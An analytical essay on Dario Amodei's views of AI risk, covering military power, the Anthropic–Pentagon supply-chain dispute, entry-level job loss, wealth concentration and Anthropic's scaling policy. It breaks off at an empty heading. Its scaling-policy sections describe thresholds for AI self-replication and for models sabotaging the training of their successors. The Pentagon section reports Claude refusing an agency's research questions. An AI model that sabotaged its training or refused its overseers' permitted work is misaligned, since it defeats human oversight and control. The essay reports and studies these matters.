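Amodei isn't sure that a country could deter an army of drones by threatening to use nuclear weapons. Powerful AI might find the country's submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. The attacker might also ignore the threat, since a drone invasion could seem less serious than a nuclear attack and the defender might not be willing to start a nuclear war over it. And if a foreign power took control through surveillance and propaganda alone, there might never be a clear moment to respond.

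Amodei presents these as possibilities and doesn't claim that deterrence will fail. He thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it, and that democracies with nuclear weapons should make their arsenals more secure. The argument about bluffing is the strongest because it only requires an attacker to doubt the defender's resolve, not to have a new way to disable nuclear forces or take over a country unnoticed.

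Another objection is that every tool has a countermeasure. Drones can fight drones, cyberdefence will improve, and people may learn to resist propaganda. Amodei replies that these defences will only work for a country whose AI is about as powerful as the attacker's, and he fears that countries may not stay evenly matched. If each generation of AI designs the next, whoever is ahead when this process takes off may get further ahead and become difficult to catch.

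Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei says that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast, which suggests that leads are short. Both claims could be true if catching up gets harder once AI does most of the research. But he doesn't estimate how large a head start would have to be, and the case for hurrying to be first depends heavily on that number.

Even a balance of power between countries would not protect people from their own governments. Amodei refers to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which rival empires can't conquer each other but each oppresses its own population. Citizens without powerful AI of their own would find it very hard to overthrow such a government.

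### Chips, arms and the race with China

Amodei's first two remedies target autocracies. He says democracies should not sell chips, chip-making tools or datacentres to the Chinese Communist Party, and calls this perhaps the most important action they can take. He rejects the argument that selling American technology around the world helps America win, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He also says democracies should arm themselves with AI, help Ukraine and Taiwan defend themselves, and use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from the inside. He gives this as the reason Anthropic works with the American military.

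In 2023 Anthropic warned that competitive races could lead nations to deploy AI systems they had no good reason to trust. A coalition that tries to build AI quickly and stay ahead is deliberately joining such a race. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, criticized the plan early on in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Core Views offers some support for his criticism, because if nobody yet knows how to make very powerful AI behave well, the winner of the race could be the first to lose control of it.

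Other critics object to how Amodei divides the world. A writer for Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, found his contrast between good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic, and was alarmed that someone who understood the danger would hand such power to the American military under its current president. This criticism overlooks how high Amodei ranks democracies among the threats, but he does recommend arming them before anyone has put his safeguards in place. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* argued, in response to the 2025 article, that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one are not the only choices. thezvi supports the chip controls but objects to the hostility around them.

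Amodei answers that autocracies would race anyway, and that chip controls would give democracies some time to spend on safety. He also argues that selling chips to China would not make it dependent on American suppliers, because it is determined to build its own chip industry either way. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the controls started the competition.

It is less convincing as a reply to the complaint about hostility. The entente is supposed to end with adversaries accepting a bargain. But in 2026 Amodei raised the possibility that autocracy will be a form of government people can't accept once powerful AI exists. A ruling party that reads this has little reason to think the bargain would let it survive, and a strong reason to race harder. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for biological weapons, where he thinks even dictatorships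 might accept restraint. An adversary that feared for its survival would be less likely to cooperate even there.

### Limits at home

The other remedies apply to everyone, including democracies. Amodei's general rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way that doesn't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This rule clearly excludes domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

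Amodei disagrees with people who think American law already forbids mass surveillance. He says the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Until recently the recordings would have been of little use because nobody could have listened to them all. AI could transcribe and connect them, and work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens. Amodei would support new civil liberties laws, or perhaps a constitutional amendment, to close such gaps.

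He is less strict about autonomous weapons and strategic advice because democracies need both. He fears that autonomous weapons will leave too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests oversight, possibly involving branches of government other than the executive. He also wants an international taboo against the worst uses of AI, some of which he thinks should count as crimes against humanity.

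In June Amodei turned these ideas into more specific proposals. He suggested that courts or a legal review panel might be able to switch off autonomous weapons, or that developers might train the weapons to respond to legitimate authority. He said the government should never use them against people inside the United States. He also wanted Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data from private companies and analysing it in bulk, which was then legal. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government, he proposed, should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI used against them.

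Amodei wants companies to face more scrutiny than ordinary corporate governance provides, since such governance exists mainly to protect shareholders. In the January essay he suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware in private or use their products for propaganda in their own favour. In June he said that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, was one useful structure, and that the industry should go further.

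Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, asks Claude to act as a check on illegitimate seizures of power. Anthropic reasons that people who seized power this way have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, who could stop them by refusing. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to ask whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud and coercion, whether they can still be held to account, and whether they are acting openly. One of the constitution's few absolute prohibitions is on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy.

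This addresses the problem Amodei starts from, the loss of people who might refuse. It protects less well against Anthropic than against Anthropic's customers, because Anthropic could train Claude to obey instead. The constitution covers only the general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

A month after the essay appeared, the American government tested Anthropic's limits on how its technology could be used. Anthropic had signed a contract in 2024 with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, Anthropic renewed the contract in 2025 with two main exceptions, which barred the department from using the company's technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

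These limits differ slightly from the ones in the essay. The ban on surveillance is the same. The company was stricter than Amodei on autonomous weapons. He had asked only for great caution, and in June he accepted that democracies might need such weapons against foreign enemies. The two exceptions didn't include propaganda, his other red line.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, directed it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to accept such a term. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these dates from a later court opinion. Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he stressed that he wanted AI to defend democracies and that the department was already using Claude for work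 such as intelligence analysis.

Besides threatening to end the contract, the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its limits. Amodei said the government had never before applied that label to an American company. He also pointed out that those last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

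On 3 March Hegseth chose the label and applied it under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts have disagreed with each other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that one was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her remark that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which it would probably not have done if it feared sabotage.

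On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind this designation covers risks from "any person", while the law in the California case concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a system. The majority therefore didn't require the government to show that Anthropic meant harm, but the dissenting judge thought the law did require this.

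*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates.

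The court's reasoning is a problem for the idea behind Claude's constitution. Anthropic wants a model that might refuse, as a conscientious soldier might, and the court accepted that it might refuse as a reason to keep it out of the military. The comparison isn't exact, because the department asked only for lawful uses and a soldier has no general right to refuse lawful orders. But Amodei's example of recorded street conversations shows why he doesn't think lawfulness is enough. The dispute was over uses that are legal only because nobody foresaw what AI would make possible.

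The Pentagon rejected the idea that a private contractor should set limits on the armed forces, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, so its position isn't simply a demand for unlimited power either. Amodei lists AI companies among the actors to watch, and a company that decides which military operations its software will support has power that no voter gave it. But Anthropic was withholding its product from two uses, which is a much smaller power than using it to control anyone, and the department could buy from someone else.

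That last point also limits what Anthropic's refusal can achieve. The department said it would contract only with AI companies that accepted any lawful use, so it will probably use models whose makers impose fewer restrictions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, did not welcome either side's control over the question. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) complains that Congress has failed to protect privacy by law and left the public to depend on the whims of private companies. Amodei also proposes such laws, which would bind the department whichever company's model it used. By November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling, but a victory would only settle how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms.

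## Job loss and the concentration of wealth

Economic disruption, Amodei's fourth kind of risk, can happen when companies buy a useful product and use it as intended, which makes it harder to forbid by law than government spying. In Core Views, Anthropic thought AI might soon automate most or all knowledge work, but used only one word to mention employment when explaining why people should worry.

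### Half of entry-level office jobs

In 2025 Amodei warned publicly that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Some people thought he meant that AI was already replacing workers, but in January 2026 he agreed that it probably wasn't. Others accused him of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every job a machine takes is lost for good.

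The forecast is hard to test. Amodei sometimes writes that AI will "displace" these jobs and sometimes that it will "disrupt" them, and a disrupted job may still exist. In 2026 he repeated the range of one to five years without saying whether he was still counting from 2025. If he was, and if he meant the jobs would disappear, half of them should be gone by 2030.

He first proposes collecting better data, because governments don't measure AI use often enough or in enough detail. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, which shows what people use Claude for, by industry, task and location, and whether they hand over a task completely or work on it with the model. The index can show where AI might be replacing work, but it covers only one company's models and can't show whether anyone lost a job. The early data came only from Anthropic's consumer products, but later releases added use through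 the programming interface that other companies use to build Claude into their software.

### What happened to the farmers

Amodei accepts that economies have always recovered from new technology, and uses farming to explain how. Better ploughs made farmers more productive, which raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole parts of the job, which made the remaining human work more valuable. If machines do 90% of a job, a worker can spend all their time on the other 10% and produce ten times as much. Eventually machines did nearly all the farm work, and most farm workers moved to factories and later to offices. About 250 years ago 90% of Americans lived on farms, but today 1% or 2% of the workforce can do the farm work that once took most of the workforce.

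The middle step also depends on demand. If each farmer produces ten times as much but people want only three times as much food, the country needs 30% of its farmers, so jobs can disappear well before machines do everything. In Amodei's account, this job loss causes only temporary trouble, because people have other useful things to do.

Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the same course, for four reasons, one of which is speed. The share of Americans on farms fell by about a third of a percentage point a year on average. Losing half of entry-level office jobs in five years would mean ten points a year, though only within that smaller group. In two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers.

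Another reason is AI's cognitive breadth. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a graduate who can't find work in one can try the others. AI may disrupt all three at once. It may also be good at whatever new jobs the economy creates, whereas a threshing machine couldn't do the factory jobs that farm workers moved into.

Amodei also thinks AI is advancing from the lowest levels of human ability to the highest. In programming, Anthropic's models went from mediocre to very strong. If the same happens throughout office work, AI will first replace people with lower intellectual ability, a trait that is harder to change than a skill or a profession. He fears these people could become an unemployed or very badly paid underclass.

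The last reason is that AI companies quickly fill the gaps in their models' abilities. A machine that makes widgets may still need someone to load it, and if loading takes 1% of the effort, the same workers can make 100 times as many widgets. An AI developer, by contrast, can collect examples of whatever its model does badly and train the next model on them. Image generators, for example, used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many users wrongly thought they always would.

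Amodei acknowledges that speed by itself would only make the transition more painful. His claim that people may have no other work to move to depends more on the breadth of AI's abilities and on developers filling the gaps in what it can do. But better training can't fill every gap. If the law requires a licensed engineer to sign a design and take responsibility for it, a more capable model still can't replace the engineer, though it might let one engineer sign off on work that would otherwise take a hundred.

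### What might protect human jobs

Amodei considers four objections. The first is that companies will adopt AI slowly. He agrees that some will take years, so he allows up to five years for the disruption of entry-level jobs, even though he suspects powerful AI will arrive much sooner. But he thinks slow adoption would only delay the disruption. Start-ups could help slow companies adopt AI, or drive them out of business while employing far fewer people. Much of the world's wealth might then end up in Silicon Valley.

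Amodei argues that moving to physical work may not protect people, because machines already do much of it and powerful AI could speed up the design of robots and then control them. Even if physical jobs were safe, he says, losing mostly cognitive jobs would still be an unprecedented shock.

Amodei is less sure about work that benefits from a human touch, but he notes that many companies already use AI for customer service and that some people find it easier to discuss personal problems with AI than with a therapist. His sister preferred Claude's bedside manner to her doctors' during a difficult pregnancy. These examples show that AI can do some of this work, but not that customers will stop paying for a person when they have the choice. His stronger argument is that such jobs would have to employ nearly everyone.

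The remaining objection comes from the economic principle of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, it will be further ahead at some tasks than at others, so both sides can gain if people do the tasks where they are least behind. Amodei replies that this logic starts to fail when AI is thousands of times more productive than people, because even tiny transaction costs could make trade pointless.

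| | Reports per hour | Drawings per hour | Reports given up to make one drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI could write five reports in the time it takes to make one drawing, so its owner would gain by giving a person three reports in exchange for a drawing. The person would gain too, because an hour spent writing reports would produce only one.

The two sides together gain four reports from the trade, but the AI can write four reports in under three seconds. If the AI needs longer than that to explain the task and check the result, the trade isn't worth making. Even if explaining and checking took no time, an hour of the person's work would be worth at most five reports, or 3.6 seconds of the AI's time. If the AI costs $10 an hour to run, the person can earn no more than one cent an hour. For the person to earn $15 an hour, the AI would have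 to cost at least $15,000 an hour to run.

Comparative advantage therefore guarantees people some work, but not a wage they can live on. It would protect them better if scarce chips and electricity kept AI time very expensive, or if AI were only a few times more productive than people at some tasks.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) searched American payroll records for early signs of disruption. They followed a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, and ranked occupations by how far language models could automate their tasks. They measured changes from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, had also commented on a draft of Amodei's essay.

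The researchers found no widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The researchers report this as a gap of 19%, because for every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations ended with 89, which is 19% less than the 110 in the others. About half of the gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these jobs disappeared.

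Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's Economic Index to identify occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and the declines were concentrated in those occupations. Where people use AI to support their own work, employment was flat or rising. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

This partly supports Amodei's picture of AI climbing a ladder, but the rungs may represent experience more than intelligence. The researchers found declines among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge people can write down and teach, and growth among experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice. Young people can gain experience, unlike innate ability, but only if someone hires them.

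Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the employment gap for young workers. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. Some of the more exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), adds that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

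Government records show a similar pattern. In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) found that over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI.

Other studies have found less of an effect. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reviews the dispute and reports that a September 2026 paper by Robert Fairlie and J. Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates. This doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop is missing from the software firm's payroll but isn't unemployed.

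According to the business blog Digital Applied (2026), a study Anthropic published in March found only a small, statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between workers who were exposed to AI and those who were not. It also found that people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to find jobs in exposed occupations, but this result was only marginally significant.

Amodei's forecast would require a much larger change than any of these studies has found. The payroll gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 36% by mid-2030, which is less than half even on the generous assumption that AI caused the whole gap. Amodei expects AI progress to speed up, so a slow start doesn't refute him, but the evidence so far doesn't establish that half of these jobs will disappear.

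### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many jobs that AI can do are also jobs that people can do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used this overlap to challenge the usual explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Entry-level hires had fallen by 14% to 29%, depending on the country (Fortune, 2026).

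*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports a correlation of 0.77 between an occupation's exposure to AI and its suitability for remote work. A study that measures only AI exposure may therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI. When Lambert and Schindler compared the two directly, remote work better explained the decline in the junior share of new hires. That share was already about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT became available, which also counts against AI as the cause.

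*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) explains why remote work might matter. At one large American company, people who sat near their colleagues received more feedback, and young workers lost the most when they were apart. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and more once they reopened, except for teams whose members worked in different places. The researchers roughly estimate that remote work explained 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since before the pandemic, a fairly small rise from 3.1% to 3.7%.

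Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found persists when they control for remote work. They also point out that remote work doesn't obviously explain why young people lost ground mainly where AI automates tasks. The gap has also kept growing, and much of the recent growth came after the period the remote-work studies cover. Remote work may have started the decline, and AI may now be adding to it.

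An older, simpler objection to both is that the whole job market for young people has weakened. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

Employers' plans suggest that AI may affect hiring more in future. In the summer of 2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. Among firms that needed entry-level workers, 31% expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring over the next two years, about 6% expected AI to increase it, and most expected no effect. Managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level worker when the job required judgement and knowledge of the context.

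They were also more likely to think AI would reduce the hiring of experienced workers (about 25%) than increase it (10%). Firms with falling revenue were especially likely to predict that AI would reduce hiring, so some managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

### When the economy no longer needs its citizens

Amodei proposes several remedies for job loss besides better data. AI companies could encourage customers to do more with the same staff rather than the same work with fewer people. Employers could find new roles for people whose work AI takes over, and might eventually be rich enough to keep paying people whose work has no economic value. Governments could tax those who gain most from AI, through either general taxes or taxes aimed at AI companies. He sees all of these measures as ways to gain time until AI can help people redesign markets.

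The first remedy conflicts with Anthropic's business. Amodei admits that any competitive AI company will have to serve some customers who want to cut costs, so a company that refused would probably lose them to a rival. Taxes are more promising because they would apply to everyone, but they require a government willing to tax the richest people in the country.

Amodei also worries that concentrated wealth could weaken democracy, which he argues ultimately depends on the economy needing the population. Workers can strike, and a government that impoverishes them loses the taxes they pay. If AI did the work and its owners paid most of the taxes, the government would have more reason to listen to the owners. Citizens could still vote, but they would have little power to enforce the result.

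The argument may underestimate the power of voting, since politicians compete for the support of retired people, who do little paid work. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and no democracy has had a population almost entirely unnecessary to its economy. Amodei says only that the social contract may stop working, which is reasonable given how little evidence there is.

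Amodei thinks this problem may already be starting. Building datacentres accounts for a substantial part of American economic growth, which ties the government's interests to those of large technology companies. He believes this makes the companies reluctant to criticise the government and leads the government to oppose regulating AI. He wrote that Anthropic had criticised official policy without suffering for it, and that its value had grown more than sixfold in a year. The Pentagon applied its supply chain label to Anthropic five weeks after the essay appeared.

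### From Rockefeller to trillions

Amodei measures the concentration of wealth by comparing the largest personal fortune with a year's national output. He puts the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller's fortune at about 2% of American GDP. The same share today would be about $600 billion, if GDP is about $30 trillion. Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote, or about 2.3%. The ratio is a fair way to compare the two men, but it doesn't mean that either owned 2% of the economy, because wealth is a stock and GDP is a yearly flow.

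He then imagines AI companies and their suppliers earning about $3 trillion a year. In a footnote, he derives this figure from the value of all human labour, which he puts at $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied a quarter of that labour at a fifth of the human price would earn $3 trillion a year.

The multiplication is right, but it relies on a very large assumption. Unless cheaper labour creates new demand, the company would replace $15 trillion of wages, a quarter of what workers earn, which is a far greater shock than the loss of half of entry-level office jobs. The company would keep $3 trillion of that money, and its customers would save the other $12 trillion. Much of the gain might therefore go to the owners of ordinary businesses, or to shoppers if competition lowered prices.

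Amodei supposes that companies with such revenue might be worth $30 trillion. Someone who owned a tenth of them would have $3 trillion, or 10% of today's American GDP. He thinks AI might make the economy grow by 10% to 20% a year, and at 15% it would double in about five years. That $3 trillion would then equal 5% of GDP, still two and a half times Rockefeller's share.

Amodei and Anthropic's other founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Someone with $3 trillion who did the same would keep $600 billion, which is as large a share of today's economy as Rockefeller's fortune was of the economy in his time. They would also probably choose where the other $2.4 trillion went. Such gifts could do a great deal of good, but they would spread money more than power, and Amodei says people in this position should give away both.

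### Why wealth has its own place

A few people who control government policy through wealth might end up with as much power as people who take it by force. Amodei separates the two cases by method, but his figures also suggest a good reason to group concentrated wealth with job loss. When a company replaces a worker with AI, the same transaction takes away the worker's wage and enriches the AI's owner. Job loss and concentrated wealth can both result without anyone planning them. A tax on the owner could help with both problems, but controls on chip exports would not.

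The disadvantage is that the essay discusses the danger from AI companies in two separate places. Amodei ranks them last among the actors who might seize power, but here he describes how their owners might become rich enough to control a state. He does not reconsider the ranking. His first defence against this kind of power is that companies should "simply choose not to be part of it".

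## Which risks Anthropic's scaling policy covers, and when it would stop

Anthropic's most detailed promise to restrain itself is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules that bases the safeguards a model needs on the dangerous things it can do. The policy covers fewer risks than Amodei's essay, and Anthropic has changed its position on when the rules should make it stop.

### The definition of 2023

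Version 1.0 of the scaling policy took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) limited its commitments to catastrophic risks, meaning large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A footnote excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", though Anthropic considered them important.

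Anthropic named two sources of catastrophic risk. One was misuse, when people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm. In announcing the policy, Anthropic gave the example of terrorists or governments making biological weapons. The other was autonomy and replication, when a system spreads and acts against the intentions of its designers or users, even though nobody is deliberately misusing it. Misuse replaced disruption, one of the two sources in Core Views.

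For practical reasons, Anthropic concentrated on the catastrophes it thought would arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. Experts can check whether a model helps people make a virus, but no test before release can show how many jobs it will eliminate. The policy needs tests because its rules are conditional. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) explained that if a model shows certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic will not release it or train a more powerful one until certain safeguards are in place. He compared AI to a car that might unexpectedly sprout a rocket booster with each new model.

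### The five kinds of risk under that definition

Autonomy risks fit the definition well, even if the system has no harmful goal, because Anthropic referred to behaviour that goes against people's intentions. A catastrophe caused by an innocent mistake could therefore count, although Amodei's five categories don't include it. The break-ins of July 2026 were the kind of event the definition describes, but they were far too small to meet it.

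Misuse for destruction also fits, but only if "directly" is read fairly loosely. When a terrorist releases a disease that a model helped to make, the terrorist's actions come between the model's help and the deaths. Since Anthropic's main example was biological weapons, it must have meant that few steps separate the model's contribution from the harm, not that the model acts alone.

Misuse for seizing power is the doubtful case, because the definition covers a violent seizure much better than a quiet one. A ruler who conquers a neighbour with AI-controlled drones might kill thousands of people, and the model would contribute to those deaths as directly as in the terrorist's case. But a ruler who uses AI to read everyone's messages and find every opponent might gain permanent control with few deaths and little damage to property. Anthropic's examples of devastation don't include loss of freedom,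 though they are only examples. This kind of control also depends on police, courts and officials, so it looks like one of the broader processes in the footnote.

ASL-3 also guards mainly against the wrong actors for this risk. Anthropic left protection against states and about ten groups with comparable resources to higher levels, but governments take the top three places in Amodei's ranking of actors who might seize power.

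Economic disruption can easily be large enough. If AI took $50,000-a-year jobs from five million people who found no other work, they would lose $250 billion a year in wages. But the footnote excludes this harm because the model plays an indirect role in a societal process. The model does the work, but employers decide whom to dismiss, and the damage depends on taxes, benefits and what other jobs exist.

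Most indirect effects, including a general loss of purpose, fail in the same way. A chatbot that talked thousands of its users into suicide might be an exception, because the harm would come directly from its conversations and no designer would have wanted it.

### What each version changed

The table shows the main changes to the risks and promises in the policy.

| Version | Added | Removed or relaxed |
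|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Thresholds for misuse and early self-replication; promise to pause | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for automated AI research | Self-replication no longer triggered ASL-3 by itself; the 2023 definition of catastrophe disappeared |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two levels for automated research | Promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below it |
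| 2.2, May 2025 | | Sophisticated insiders no longer counted among the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Threshold for sabotage by AI systems; public safety goals; regular Risk Reports | Radiological and nuclear weapons; the lower level for automated research; the general promise to pause |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | More outside review; new tests for automated research | The fixed 2018–2024 baseline for measuring research progress |

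Some of these changes were corrections. The first threshold for self-replication was a 50% success rate on tasks a model would need to complete to survive on its own and gather resources. In version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic concluded that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, didn't require ASL-3. It replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that would prompt further tests once a model could do software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

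Anthropic's decision to drop its deadline for defining ASL-4 is harder to defend. In 2023 Amodei told the summit that Anthropic had to define ASL-4 rigorously by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic removed this rule in version 2.1, less than two months before it first activated ASL-3. It explained in its changelog that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in neat levels, and promised to review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That may be a better way to organise the policy, but it also meant that Anthropic never had to meet the deadline.

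Cyberattacks became less prominent as the policy developed. Version 1.0 required experts to test ASL-3 models for cyber misuse before release. In version 2.0 Anthropic said only that it would keep assessing the risk, and version 3.0 has no threshold for it. The list of changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mentions new thresholds only for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Amodei's list for mandatory testing, by contrast, began with cybersecurity. Anthropic has filters against hacking, but the policy doesn't specify how dangerous a model's hacking must become before stronger filters are required.

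### Automated research

Automated AI research isn't one of Amodei's five kinds of risk because it mainly speeds up the others. Anthropic first mentioned it in 2023, in its early guesses about ASL-4, where it worried that a malicious group might steal a model and use it to build more dangerous ones. By version 2.0 of the policy, Anthropic worried more broadly that models could accelerate research so much that AI would improve faster than the company could test it and respond.

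Under version 2.0, the threshold would be reached if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or if AI progress accelerated dramatically. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computation. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computation used to train leading models had grown about 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8 and improvements made after the main training a factor of 3. Together, these multiply to about 35-fold growth a year. Two years of such progress in one would be 35 times 35, or roughly 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

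The lower threshold soon became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that that ability was becoming difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with one for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

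Anthropic avoided few new requirements by making its threshold for automated research much more demanding, even if a model was about to cross the old one. Crossing the old threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written argument that the risk from misaligned models was acceptable. The second requirement survived in another form. Anthropic had promised to write reports on sabotage risk for its most capable models anyway, and it added an earlier threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, such as by tampering with the training of their successors.

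In version 3.4, Anthropic made that test more precise. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the speed means fitting two years of progress into one, so if AI normally becomes 9 times better in a year by this measure, it would have to become 81 times better. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, because twice as much work doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

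Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. But a researcher also decides which experiments to run and whether to believe the results, so the figure can't show how close Claude is to the threshold.

### Power without a threshold

Anthropic never made concentration of power a threshold. The closest it came before 2026 was a footnote about highly persuasive AI, which is relevant to Amodei's fear of propaganda. Anthropic recognised the danger but thought it was too poorly understood to justify a commitment.

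Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) greatly widened the definition of catastrophic risk. It now covers the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", even when a model does not cause them directly. A permanent dictatorship could qualify, and perhaps the collapse of paid work could too. But the policy acts through its thresholds, and none of them concerns dictatorship or jobs.

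The policy's threshold for automated research comes closest to covering the use of AI to gain power. Anthropic says it applies to fields where rapid progress could suddenly upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research, because that is easier to assess and is probably the field that suits AI systems best. A model could therefore excel at censorship or military strategy without reaching the threshold.

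Some of the safeguards at this threshold are more relevant. Anthropic thinks developers should be able to show that even a malicious insider with full access couldn't use a model to cause a catastrophe, and that the controls restrain everyone up to the chief executive. These safeguards would help against an employee who secretly trained a model to obey only him. Earlier, version 2.2 had excluded sophisticated insiders from its standard for preventing theft, because Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, while many more would-be terrorists could use a trick for getting around its safeguards. That reasoning makes sense for biological weapons, but one insider may be enough to seize power.

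However, Anthropic recommends the limits on insiders for the whole industry and doesn't promise to meet them alone. Anthropic itself plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy give final approval to the Risk Reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had a way to check the reports, because it can request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers.

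### The promise to pause

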